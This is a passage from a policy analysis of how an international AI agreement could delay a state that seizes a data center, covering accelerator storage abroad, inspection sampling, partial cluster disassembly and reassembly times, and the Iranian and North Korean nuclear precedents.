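1. A run of this size would suit a model with about 900 billion parameters. Training takes about 16 bytes of accelerator memory per parameter, or 14.4 terabytes in total. Each server has 640 gigabytes, so the host spreads each copy of the model over 32 servers, which leaves some room to spare. The site has enough servers for 390 copies.
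2. The 32 servers work like an assembly line. Each one handles some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. Each link in the line would carry about 19 gigabits per second in each direction, so an ordinary 25-gigabit connection is enough. A typical H100 server has eight 400-gigabit connections for AI traffic.
3. The 390 copies then exchange corrections over the same 25-gigabit connections, which takes about 36 seconds. With 60 million tokens per step, the calculation between exchanges takes only about three seconds. If the copies exchange after every step, the run takes about 140 days instead of 11.6. If they exchange after every 100 steps, it takes about 13 days.

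Real training would be slower than this. Copies that exchange less often learn less from the same amount of computation, and combining hundreds of them may cause problems that small experiments don't reveal. But even if the host needed twice as much computation, it would finish about 26 days after getting the network to work.

The parts it would need are easy to find. A few hundred ordinary switches could connect 12,500 servers at 25 gigabits per second, and any large telephone company or cloud provider has them. The parties could also withhold the servers' network cards, but ordinary servers contain those too.

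Withholding the fast network probably adds a few weeks of delay, plus some chance that the host fails because its engineers have never trained a model without one. It is not safe to assume a delay of several years, even if the backlog of laser orders might suggest one. Withholding the network does nothing to stop a host that only wants to run a trained model.

The low-bandwidth pods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* are instead meant to help inspectors rule out a secret training run while they are on site to check the cables. The pods don't help much once the host has sent the inspectors home.

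### Where to keep the parts

The storage location determines how long the host needs to recover the original parts. Storing them in another building on the same site protects them from fire, theft and the operator's staff, but soldiers who seize the data hall can seize that building the same day.

Storing the parts in a warehouse elsewhere in the host state is somewhat better. If a general or provincial governor seizes the data center without the national government's support, the stored parts may stay under friendly control. The separation can also gain time in a badly organized coup. It adds almost no protection against a planned seizure by the national government, which can send soldiers to both places at the same time.

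The six-month target above would require storing 93,600 of the reference site's accelerators, or 11,700 boards of eight. If each boxed board took up 0.2 cubic meters, about 30 large trucks could carry them all 500 kilometers overnight. Foreign guards at the warehouse could raise the alarm, but like the inspectors at the data center, they couldn't hold off an army.

Storing parts in another country is the only arrangement that withstands a well-planned seizure, because the host government can't recover them by giving orders to its own police. It has to persuade or threaten another government, steal the parts, or invade. All of these are possible, but they take time and are much more likely to provoke a response.

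If the United States stored China's accelerators, it would hold a large stock of chips that it could install in its own servers. A smaller country without large data centers would be a better place to store them, and it could still run the warehouse, which needs little electricity and no AI engineers.

A small country may give in to pressure, so the parties could divide the stock among several countries. Suppose three countries each held 31,200 accelerators and one returned its share to the host. With the 6,400 still running, the host would then have 37,600 accelerators and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 31 days, compared with 181 days using only the 6,400. Splitting the stock limits the loss if one country gives in, but even that loss could defeat the six-month target.

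The owner of the chips also has reason to worry, because a country storing them could refuse to return them. This is the kind of leverage that Brookings fears from host states, and it may be the biggest political obstacle. For the measure to work, a state would have to accept that it can't get its most valuable computing equipment back without a foreign government's cooperation.

### From removal to return

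A workable procedure for storing accelerators abroad might have six steps. The times and quantities are estimates.

1. **Choose the part and the amount.** The parties agree on a forbidden activity and a delay, calculate how many accelerators can stay in use across the whole host state, and store the rest. Whole boards are easier to handle than single accelerators.
2. **Test and remove.** Each board runs a short standard job while inspectors watch. Otherwise the host could hand over broken boards and keep the good ones. If two people need an hour for each board, 11,700 boards take 23,400 hours of work, or about ten weeks for 60 technicians.
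3. **Pack and seal.** Technicians put each board in an antistatic bag and a numbered crate. Inspectors record the serial numbers of the accelerators, close the crate with a seal that nobody can open and restore without leaving marks, and photograph it.
4. **Transfer custody.** The host announces the shipment 14 days ahead, as the MIRI draft already requires for transfers. Inspectors travel with the crates, because boxed accelerators on a truck are easier to steal than accelerators in a running server. At the warehouse, the storing state guards the building and the inspectors keep the seal records. The owner may station observers there to make sure that nobody uses or takes apart its hardware.
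5. **Count.** Inspectors check the seals regularly and open some crates to test the contents.
6. **Return under control.** The owner asks for a certain number of boards and gives a reason, and at least two other parties have to agree. The boards go back in small batches, each only after inspectors have found the previous batch installed where it should be. For repairs, a broken board comes out of the cluster before a working one goes in.

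A patient host could exploit the last step by reporting more failures than it had, collecting the replacements and keeping the supposedly broken boards. Inspectors therefore need to see each board reported broken and confirm that it doesn't work. They should also destroy it or put it in storage, since the host's engineers might be able to repair it.

### Seals, counts and unexplained purchases

A host that is preparing to defeat this arrangement has to get accelerators out of storage or find others. Either should leave traces.

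A broken seal is the easiest sign of tampering to notice, but it often has an innocent cause, such as a careless forklift driver. Inspectors can open the crate and test the board to find out whether there was tampering. They should do this within a fixed time, perhaps 48 hours, so that the storing state can't delay them indefinitely. Several broken seals in one part of the warehouse are more worrying than the same number scattered around it.

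Scanning every crate is fairly cheap. At one minute each, 11,700 crates take 195 hours. Opening them is much slower, so inspectors would test only a random sample. If a fraction f of the boards is missing or fake, each random check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a good board. The probability that n checks all do so is (1 − f)^n, which leaves this probability of finding at least one bad board:

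P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With 1 percent missing and 300 checks, P is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

| Share missing or fake | Accelerators | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4,680 | More than 99.9 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 936 | 95 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 94 | 26 percent | 2,995 |

One percent of the accelerators, or 936 H100-equivalents, could reach the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP limit in about 12 days. The parties should base the number of checks on what the missing accelerators could do. If 94 missing accelerators would be a serious problem, 300 checks on one visit aren't enough. Twelve monthly visits with 300 fresh random checks each would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one bad board, though possibly not until late in the year.

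The formula also assumes that a check always catches a fake. If inspectors only weigh the crates, and a fake passes half the time, a 1 percent loss is as hard to find as a 0.5 percent loss, and the chance of finding it with 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 percent. Inspectors must also pick the crates themselves, on the day, and count the contents of all warehouses at the same time so that nobody can move boards from one to another between visits.

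Purchases give a warning that doesn't depend on access to the warehouse. A host that wanted replacements for 93,600 stored accelerators would have to order them many months ahead from a few companies that know their large customers. Its purchases of ordinary switches, cables and memory would be much harder to interpret, because every growing cloud company buys these. The parties could limit the spares at each monitored site to a declared share of the installed equipment and treat anything above it as a reason for an inspection. They would have to base that share on experience, since parts fail every day in a cluster of this size and an operator with too few spares would soon have good reason to complain.

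## Keeping clusters partly unassembled

A state may refuse to store its accelerators abroad for fear of losing them. The parties could instead leave the hardware on site but take the clusters apart. A host that seized the site would have every part it needed, so the delay would be only the commissioning time (c in the delay formula). Commissioning probably takes an experienced team two to four weeks in a building with working power and cooling.

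### From a delivered rack to a running cluster

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack of 72 accelerators. Each accelerator is worth roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents, so about 560 of these racks would match the reference site. Nvidia's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* lists 18 server trays, nine trays of switches that link the accelerators within the rack, and eight power shelves. Dell sells complete racks designed for fast setup, so much of the delicate work happens before delivery. The rest takes eight steps:

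1. **Place the racks.** Technicians look for transport damage, let the racks adjust to the room's temperature and humidity, and move them into position.
2. **Connect power.** Electricians connect the racks and test them for electrical safety, but the servers stay off.
3. **Fill the cooling loop.** Gonzalez, Wächter and colleagues, in *Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper*, recommend testing for leaks with gas, flushing the loop, filling it with coolant and letting out trapped air. For its liquid-cooled network switches, Nvidia allows under a minute for a pressure check and two to three minutes for filling. A switch that has lost pressure needs a 12-hour leak test.
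4. **Cable the network.** A cluster of 4,088 H100s needed more than 12,000 connections, according to Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model*, an AI company's account of a 2024 project.
5. **Load firmware.** Engineers update each tray's management controller first and then the tray itself, turning the power fully off and on after each update. They set up one server and copy its configuration to the others.
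6. **Test under load.** Servers run demanding calculations alone and then in groups. One of Imbue's tests could take 12 to 24 hours to reveal a fault.
7. **Find and repair faults.** Technicians reseat cables, replace broken parts and repeat the tests.
8. **Start the first large job.** Some problems appear only when the whole cluster works together.

The seventh step is the hardest to predict. About 10 percent of Imbue's servers failed to start, mostly because of physical faults, and about a quarter had internal cables that needed reseating. The installers had also followed a faulty wiring plan, which produced eight separate networks instead of one. After the rewiring, many network ports failed once they had to carry traffic. The engineers eventually pushed as much data as possible through every port at once and disabled the ones that failed.

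More workers speed up placing racks, filling cooling loops, plugging in cables and replacing parts, because technicians can work on hundreds of racks at the same time. They can't shorten a 12-hour leak test or a 24-hour diagnostic. Firmware takes about as long for one rack as for many, provided that the management network can handle the traffic. Network faults depend on a few engineers who understand the whole system. A simple estimate of commissioning time is therefore:

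c = F + W / (n × h)

F is the fixed time in days, W is the labor in person-hours, n is the number of technicians and h is the hours each works per day. Doubling the number of technicians halves only the second term.

A host in a hurry could skip some tests but would risk cooling problems. RDP's *Commissioning a Liquid-Cooled AI Rack* warns of clogged cooling plates, slow leaks and trapped air that makes servers overheat and slow down. Nvidia says that turning on one of its liquid-cooled switches before it is filled with coolant may cause significant damage.

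A single rack can be set up and tested very quickly. CoreWeave (2026), a cloud company, announced on June 1 that it had done this with a rack of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI hardware. Mentat, a news site, puts the time from delivery to validation at about 6.5 hours. However, CoreWeave had prepared with Nvidia for months, and a single rack has no wider network to debug.

### Why construction times overstate the delay

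The four-month record that Finke uses for his notice period is close to the time reported for Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. Nvidia (2024) says that the facility and its 100,000 accelerators took 122 days to build, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. But Fortune (2024) described the cluster as set up on September 3 and said xAI had selected the site only in June, which leaves about 95 days at most. Either work began before xAI selected the site, or Nvidia counted to a later date.

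A host that seized a finished site would already have the building, power and cooling, so the 19 days are a better guide than the 122 to how long it would be delayed. But the 19 days run only to the start of training, which may have used only part of the cluster, so full assembly may have taken longer.

Gigawatt sites take longer, from one to 3.6 years after construction starts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The shortest time was xAI's 12-month plan for Colossus 2, which was due to reach a gigawatt in February 2026. Elon Musk announced in January that it had done so, but satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. By mid-June, Epoch AI estimated at least 830 megawatts for the servers alone. Adding its usual allowance for cooling and other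 overhead gives slightly over a gigawatt, so the build took about 16 months at most. That is still fast, and Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate of six months for the site's first 200 megawatts, compared with around 15 months for other companies' large clusters.

Meta's experience in Ohio is a closer comparison to a seizure because the buildings already existed. The Information reports that Meta replaced ordinary servers with AI racks in five data centers "in a matter of months". Epoch AI estimates that capacity at Meta's Prometheus site grew from 490,000 to 760,000 H100-equivalents between February 27 and May 28, 2026, or 3,000 a day. At that rate, the reference site would take 33 days to equip. But some of Meta's equipment had probably been in place for weeks before it came into use.

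A finished building doesn't always contain a working cluster. Epoch AI had estimated that four of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, were operating by spring 2026. In April, its *Changelog* recorded a revision back to two, after Oracle implied in a post that only 200 megawatts were running. Epoch AI also moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November.

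*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that a building shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets and that the wait for power averages four years. A host that seizes a site avoids most of these delays. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, but this includes interior construction as well as installing racks and networks.

After a seizure, the host would presumably have to work without Nvidia's deployment team, which Nvidia strongly recommends to every NVL72 customer. But a newer version of Nvidia's management software supports sites without an outside connection, so a host with trained engineers could do without the team.

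### Three places to stop

The parties could leave the racks complete but not networked together, take the servers out of the racks, or also take the accelerator boards out of the servers. The table compares these options for the reference site's 12,500 servers. Its figures are rough estimates that assume two person-hours per server for network cables, two more to put a server back in its rack, and another four to reinstall its board. They also assume that technicians work 10 hours a day and that leak tests, firmware, load tests and repairs add a fixed 10 days.

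| Stopping point | Labor | Delay with 500 technicians | Delay with 2,000 | Likely handling damage | Work to return it to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racks built but not networked | 25,000 hours | 15 days | 11 days | Low: dirty or worn connectors | Connect cables, test the network |
| Servers out of racks | 50,000 hours | 20 days | 13 days | Moderate: dropped servers, leaking couplings | Also install servers, connect power and cooling, test for leaks |
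| Boards out of servers | 100,000 hours | 30 days | 15 days | High: bent connectors, loose internal cables | Also install boards, refit cooling plates and internal cables |

With 500 technicians, taking out the boards causes twice the delay of leaving the racks unnetworked, but with 2,000 it adds only four days. The host could shorten all of these times a little by testing the first racks while technicians assemble the last.

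Leaving out the network puts the least strain on the hardware, but it is also the easiest measure to get around. A host willing to train over the slower network described earlier could start with one cable per server. If each cable took five minutes, 500 technicians could connect all 12,500 servers in about two hours, though they would still have to configure and test the network.

Taking servers out of racks involves heavy lifting. Imbue's servers, for example, weighed about 200 pounds each. Modern designs make parts of the job easier. According to Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster*, the servers at Colossus have quick-release cooling connectors and trays that technicians can pull out without removing the server from the rack.

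Gonzalez and colleagues recommend draining liquid-cooled parts for storage and sealing them with an inert gas such as nitrogen, which prevents corrosion and biological growth. Someone then has to check the pressure periodically and add more gas. If coolant is left inside the equipment, it can deteriorate over several years.

Removing boards carries the greatest risk of damage. Imbue's engineers suspected that people had disturbed the fragile internal cables whenever they worked on the accelerators. If the same share of servers needed repair at the reference site as at Imbue, technicians would have to reopen 3,125 of them. Newer equipment reduces the damage and the delay. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin trays contain no cables, fans or hoses, which cuts assembly from hours to one minute. Taking these trays apart might therefore add almost no delay.

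The one-month target for a 10^26 FLOP run requires about 18 days of added delay. Removing the servers or boards adds that much delay against 500 technicians, but none of the three measures does against 2,000. The six-month target requires 170 days, far more than any of them adds.

Keeping a cluster partly unassembled delays smaller training runs less, because the host can start them before reassembling the whole site. Even with the boards removed, 500 technicians could reassemble 625 servers, or 5,000 accelerators, in a day. Those accelerators would need only 2.3 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the host could probably pass the MIRI draft's limit within about a week. To run a seized model, the host might need only one or two working servers.

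### Why a hurried cluster performs badly

The delay estimates so far assume that the cluster works once assembled. Parts of a large cluster fail often, and a single failure can stop a training job that uses thousands of accelerators.

If each network link fails once in five years, one of 100,000 links will fail about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, gives a similar estimate, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives about 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Imbue's rule of thumb for the newest hardware is that 3 percent of machines break every week. At the reference site, that would be 375 servers a week, or one every 27 minutes. IBM reported a lower rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026).

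New clusters can be much less reliable. In *SIGMA* (2025), Microsoft researchers describe a cluster of more than 1,600 accelerators that initially had 5.52 disruptions a day. Jobs on more than 1,440 accelerators had a median time to failure of 2.67 hours. The share of the cluster's capacity that went to useful work eventually rose 7.9-fold to 94.45 percent, which implies that it started at about 12 percent. Part of the problem was immature software for a new type of accelerator, so a seized cluster of H100s would probably be more reliable at the start.

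Even established hardware can fail often when a cluster is new. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports high initial failure rates among thousands of accelerators. Machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the engineers excluded these machines before large runs. With this and other measures, the cluster reached 99 percent effective training time.

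The effect on a training run depends on how quickly the host recovers from each failure. If a job runs for M hours between failures and takes R hours to restart, it spends this share of its time on useful work:

M / (M + R)

If the job runs for half an hour between failures and then takes 2.5 hours to recover (Microsoft's initial average recovery time), it makes progress only 17 percent of the time. A 10^26 FLOP run at the reference site would then take about 70 days instead of 11.6. Microsoft later cut recovery to under 10 minutes, which would raise the share to 75 percent and shorten the run to about 15 days. Real runs would take somewhat longer because each failure also destroys the work done since the last saved copy.

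Poor reliability could therefore delay an inexperienced host longer than assembly would. But it is a weak basis for an agreement, because a prepared host could write good recovery software in advance, keep spare servers ready and leave out unreliable ones. Imbue trained on 100 to 200 servers while its engineers were still repairing the network.

### Timing a reassembly drill

The parties could replace some of these guesses with measurements by taking part of a cluster apart and timing a skilled team as they reassemble it. Nobody appears to have published such a drill, so the parties would have to design one from scratch.

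Inspectors might choose 64 servers at random, containing 512 accelerators. The team would get the tools, spare parts and software that a prepared host would have. Observers would record the labor, the waiting time and every fault. Timing would stop only after the servers had run a standard training job for 24 hours at an agreed speed, because a cluster that starts and then crashes isn't finished.

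The parties should scale labor and waiting time separately. Suppose the drill takes 512 person-hours, or eight per server, plus four days of unavoidable waiting. The full site would need 100,000 person-hours, which would take 500 technicians 20 days, or 24 days including the waiting time.

This estimate could be too high, because people get faster with practice. If the average labor per server fell by 10 percent each time the number of assembled servers doubled, it would drop from eight hours to about 3.6 hours by the end of the job. The labor would then take nine days, and the whole job would take 13 days.

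The estimate could also be too short. Sixty-four servers need only a few switches, so the drill could miss faults in the upper layers of a large network. Imbue found that its network could no longer route around failures reliably once about 10 percent of it had problems. Testing the complete network separately before taking it apart would give the parties a better idea of how many such faults to expect. They should still plan on the 13 days, because they need a delay that a capable host can't easily beat.

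A drill also trains whoever takes part in it. The host's technicians would learn which connectors break, how to label the cables and which tests they can safely skip, and they could keep the software they wrote. A safer drill would use technicians from other countries, working on the same equipment at another site, and give the host only the final time. Even then, if the time is short, the host would learn that it could assemble the cluster quickly.

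The host's staff will learn through ordinary work even if they are kept out of drills. If 375 servers break each week, the people who repair them will soon know how to remove and reinstall parts. They will have less experience starting a whole cluster at once, so drills should especially avoid teaching them that.

### Fitting partial assembly around permitted use

Of the three stopping points, leaving out the network between racks interferes least with daily use, because the servers still work. Many models fit in a single server, and a GB300 rack has up to 40 terabytes of fast memory, enough for models with trillions of parameters. The site could keep serving users without the connections needed for a large training run.

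The servers would still need some connection to receive requests, and ordinary 25-gigabit links would be enough for the slow training method described earlier. One-gigabit links could carry a great deal of text but would make that method at least 19 times slower, lengthening a 10^26 FLOP run from 11.6 days to more than seven months. The host would respond by installing faster links, so the delay would last as long as the installation took.

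An operator that has taken out servers or boards can't put them back every time demand rises, because each return to service requires new leak tests and causes faults and some handling damage. Rebuilding 1,000 servers from separate boards would take about 8,000 person-hours, not counting repairs. The operator would also want to use the dismantled stock for spare parts, and those parts would need the same controls as boards returning from storage abroad.

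## What happened when nuclear equipment was dismantled and stored

No state has taken an AI cluster apart under an agreement, so nobody has tested the delay estimates for stored or unassembled hardware. The closest precedents are nuclear. North Korea in 2007 and Iran in 2015 agreed to take working equipment out of service, kept most of it on their own soil under international seals, and later resumed the work that the agreements had stopped. Officials and scientists had estimated beforehand how long a reversal would take, so some of their figures can be checked against what happened.

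### Iran's centrifuges

Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Fuel for power reactors is typically less than 5 percent uranium-235, and bomb material is about 90 percent. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so Iran piped 164 or 174 of them together into a cascade, much as an operator networks accelerators into a cluster.

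According to *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide to the 2015 agreement, Iran had installed about 19,500 centrifuges at two plants and was using about 9,900 of them to enrich uranium. The agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), let Iran keep 5,060 centrifuges in the main plant at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow, a smaller plant in tunnels near the city of Qom, but Iran had to stop enriching uranium at Fordow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges.

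Under *Annex I* of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which contains the technical terms, most of the centrifuges Iran removed stayed at the same Natanz plant. They were stored in Hall B with the pipes, valves and power equipment that had served them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the hall continuously and could use electronic seals that reported their own status. Iran could take a centrifuge out only to replace a broken one, after the IAEA had confirmed the fault. It also couldn't build more of its basic model, the IR-1, while it had over 500 in stock.

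Iran removed 4,112 IR-1 centrifuges in about four weeks, or about 147 a day, according to an analysis cited in World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. If Iran could reinstall centrifuges at the same rate, 13,000 would take about three months. Reinstallation would probably take longer, because workers also have to reconnect and test the pipes.

Iran made permanent changes to only a few items. One was the core vessel, or calandria, of an unfinished reactor at Arak, whose spent fuel would have contained plutonium, the other material used in bombs. Iran removed the vessel and filled its openings with concrete. Iran kept the vessel, but the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirms that it was unusable for any future nuclear application. At the Natanz pilot plant, Iran also wrecked one centrifuge cascade by removing the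 rotors, injecting epoxy resin into the pipes and stripping out the electrical systems.

Iran had about 8,300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas in October 2015 and was allowed to keep only 300, so it shipped most of its stock to Russia that December.

Before these changes, Iran would have needed two to three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. US officials said the agreement raised this to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2019). The officials apparently assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although it would more probably have used secret ones. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* notes that such figures also depend on guesses about how many centrifuges would break and how fast Iran could install more.

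Storing centrifuges probably accounts for only part of the increase in breakout time. Iran's centrifuge total fell by a factor of about three, while the breakout time rose by a factor of four to six. The smaller uranium stock presumably explains much of the rest.

### How Iran went back

The United States announced in May 2018 that it was leaving the agreement. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then exceeded them in steps:

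- **July 2019:** Its uranium stock passed 300 kilograms. A week later the IAEA confirmed that Iran was enriching above the 3.67 percent limit, to about 4.5 percent by Iran's own figure.
- **September 2019:** It began installing and testing forbidden numbers and types of advanced centrifuges at the Natanz pilot plant.
- **November 2019:** It started enriching uranium at Fordow again, in two cascades of 174 IR-1s.
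- **February 2021:** It ended the extra monitoring that the agreement required.
- **April 2021:** It began enriching to 60 percent with IR-6s, a newer model.

Iran needed nothing from storage for the July steps, because it only had to run its remaining machines beyond the agreement's limits. Restarting enrichment at Fordow was almost as easy, because the agreement had left four cascades there with nearly all their equipment. Two were idle and two were still spinning, so Iran could start enriching by feeding in uranium. Some of the advanced machines it installed in September may have come from Hall B, where it had stored the pilot plant's earlier advanced machines.

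By March 2022, 32 months after Iran first exceeded a limit, a State Department official put its breakout time at as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The thousands of old IR-1s probably did little to shorten the breakout time, because Iran by then had better centrifuges and uranium already enriched most of the way to weapons grade.

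Returning the equipment to storage wouldn't have restored the full one-year breakout time. State Department officials said that even if Iran resumed its obligations, its breakout time would be shorter than before because of what it had learned from running advanced centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* likewise notes that Iran could dilute its uranium and remove its machines, but its engineers would keep their knowledge. A host that ran a forbidden cluster for a year and then agreed to put the chips back in crates would also keep what it had learned, along with copies of any models it had trained.

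Iran never rushed to build a bomb from within the limits, so the one-year estimate was never tested. It moved slowly enough for other governments to negotiate, and the US and Israeli airstrikes on its nuclear facilities came in June 2025, almost six years after the first breach. The case is therefore better evidence about a slow takeover than about a sudden seizure.

### Disabling North Korea's plutonium plants

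North Korea made plutonium at Yongbyon in three stages. One plant made uranium fuel rods, a small reactor irradiated them, and a reprocessing plant separated the plutonium. The reactor could produce about six kilograms a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

In October 2007, North Korea agreed with the United States and four other countries to disable all three plants. US officials wanted any restart to take 12 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*. The parties agreed on 11 steps, and North Korea completed eight before it stopped in April 2009.

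| Plant | What North Korea did | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel fabrication | Removed and stored three dissolver tanks, seven conversion furnaces, two casting furnaces and eight lathes | Disabling its unused fuel rods |
| Reactor | Cut the outdoor cooling pipes and demolished the cooling tower; moved about 6,400 of 8,000 spent fuel rods to a pool | Removing the other rods and the drives that move the control rods |
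| Reprocessing | Cut two of four steam lines; removed a crane and the machinery that moved and cut up spent fuel | Nothing on the list, but the list left out the plutonium laboratories |

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited North Korea in February 2008. His report, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008), describes the dismantling as significant but reversible, because the country had stored all the equipment it removed. He estimated that restarting everything would take 6 to 12 months, or 12 to 18 months if North Korea finished unloading the reactor and gave up its unused fuel.

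That unused fuel was the most valuable item left on the list. Hecker thought bending the rods would add several months to a restart, and selling them would add about a year. North Korea would do neither without further concessions.

North Korea also used the pace of the work as leverage. Its workers first unloaded 80 spent fuel rods a day, which would have emptied the reactor in 100 days. When promised fuel oil arrived late, they slowed to 30 a day and later to 10. A state dismantling its clusters could do the same, so an agreement that gives benefits in return should tie each benefit to a set amount of completed work.

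### How quickly the plants restarted

North Korea first reversed some of the work in September 2008, during a dispute over the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. It asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant, and it moved some equipment out of storage. The United States took North Korea off the list in October, and by November the equipment was back in storage. Other governments had been able to tell from the seals what was happening, but North Korea could have the seals removed just by asking the inspectors.

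On April 14, 2009, North Korea told the inspectors to leave, and this time the break lasted. Experts had estimated that the reprocessing plant would need six to eight weeks to restart and another three to four months to process the spent fuel. North Korea announced a restart 11 days after the order. It later said it had finished reprocessing all 8,000 rods by the end of August, about four and a half months after the inspectors left.

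No outsider could verify either date, and North Korea may have had a head start from its work the previous September. If its account is right, the restart was much faster than the experts expected, but the whole job took about as long as their shortest combined estimate.

The reactor stayed off for another four years, and the reason doesn't seem to have been technical. Hecker (2008), in *Technical Assessment of DPRK nuclear program and prospects*, estimated that North Korea could run the reactor within weeks on the fuel still inside it, without a cooling tower, or within 6 to 12 months with a full load of fuel and a new tower.

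The 2007 steps had covered only plutonium, and North Korea spent part of those four years on another route to bomb material, uranium enrichment. In November 2010 it showed visitors a new enrichment plant with 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker's *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* places the plant at the fuel fabrication site. US intelligence judged that North Korea couldn't have built and started it in under 20 months without earlier work or foreign help.

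On April 2, 2013, North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor. Satellite images showed that construction had begun sometime after February 7. On August 31, they showed steam rising from the generator building, according to 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013). A stream of hot water followed in September, which 38 North's *More Evidence That North Korea Has Restarted Its 5 MWe Reactor* (2013) treats as the sign of a running reactor. The restart took about five months from the announcement and less than seven from the first visible work.

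### The tower that North Korea didn't need

The cooling tower was the only large structure that North Korea destroyed. It blew the tower up on television in June 2008, partly because the Bush administration wanted a "striking visual". 38 North's *Satellite Images Show New Construction at North Korea’s Plutonium Production Reactor* (2013) estimated that rebuilding it would have taken up to six months.

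North Korea never rebuilt the cooling tower. Instead, it cooled the reactor with river water, laying new pipes to a pump house it had built for another reactor next door. 38 North had predicted this in April 2013, noting that Syria's copy of the reactor had used a pump house from the start. Hecker had also warned in February 2008 that North Korea might find another way to get rid of the steam.

In the delay formula, destroying the tower ruled out recovery and slowed replacement, but North Korea could still do without it.

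The workaround made the reactor less reliable. Floods in July 2013 covered the water intakes with sand, and North Korea seems to have run temporary pipes to a nearby pond, according to 38 North's *Nuclear Safety Problems at North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Facility?* (2014). In autumn 2014 the reactor was off for about ten weeks, longer than routine maintenance would take, though it isn't clear that cooling was the cause. Outside analysts could also no longer use steam from the tower as one sign that the reactor was running.

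Neglect did more lasting damage than the explosives. During an earlier freeze, from 1994 to 2003, part of the fuel plant deteriorated so badly that North Korea abandoned the building. Hecker also judged that two larger, unfinished reactors could not be salvaged. The 2007 agreement banned maintenance on the disabled equipment, and Yongbyon's officials told him they would eventually lose the ability to restart it.

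Boxed accelerators would probably survive years of neglect much better than a chemical plant would. Pumps and cooling loops might not, but a host can replace them.

### What carries over to AI chips

The two cases allow a rough comparison between estimates and outcomes.

| Measure | Estimate beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing parts in storage | 6–8 weeks to restart, then 3–4 months to process the fuel | Restart announced after 11 days; work finished after about 4.5 months, by North Korea's account |
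| Reactor disabled and tower demolished | 6–12 months to restart with a full load of fuel | Running about 5 months after the announcement |
| Iran's centrifuge and uranium limits | At least a year to make material for one bomb | As little as a week, 32 months after the first breach |
| Arak vessel filled with concrete | Permanently unusable | No part in the fall in Iran's breakout time |

Storing equipment inside North Korea delayed its restart by months at most once the government decided to go ahead. The actual times were close to or below the shortest estimates, so parties to an AI agreement should plan on the low end of any estimated time for reassembling a cluster. They should also expect a host to start with whatever equipment was left connected, as Iran did at Fordow.

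Permanent changes lasted longer, but they delayed the host only when it could not easily work around the missing part. The Arak vessel is weaker evidence than it looks, because Iran could pursue enrichment instead and had little need for the reactor. If the parties destroy anything, accelerators are therefore a better target than pumps or transformers.

Both cases add to the doubts about the six-month target for delay. The strikes on Iran came years after its first breach. In North Korea, nobody reversed the restart, and Open Nuclear Network (2026) reports that the country's nuclear facilities have operated and expanded for years with almost no independent access. Each host either moved slowly or already had nuclear weapons, so a sudden seizure of an AI site might bring a faster response.

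A restarted cluster would also produce results much sooner than a restarted nuclear facility. North Korea's reactor needed about a year to make one bomb's worth of plutonium, which then had to be separated by reprocessing. Iran's breakout time counted only the time to produce the material for a bomb. US intelligence thought in 2015 that the other steps toward a weapon would take about a year, though Iran could work on them while producing the material. If reassembling the reference site took five months, as restarting North Korea's reactor did, a 10^26 FLOP run would add only 11.6 days.

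Chips also become outdated faster than reactors. Yongbyon's reactor dated from the 1980s and was still worth restarting after six years of shutdown. An H100 stored for six years would be far behind newer accelerators and would probably have lost most of its resale value, so owners would resist long storage more than a nuclear agency might. The stored chips could still be dangerous if an agreement stopped the production of new accelerators, because they would remain among the best available.

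Iran and North Korea owned the equipment, and their own engineers had run it for years. Chips at a consolidated facility may belong to a foreign company, whose staff could leave and whose government would have its own reason to respond to a seizure.

Advanced accelerators would also be harder to replace than centrifuges or enriched uranium. Iran could make newer centrifuges while its old ones sat in Hall B, and it could enrich more uranium to replace what it had sent to Russia. Few states can make advanced accelerators, so storing them abroad should delay most hosts longer than sending uranium abroad delayed Iran.

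## Locking hardware so that only authorized parties can restart it

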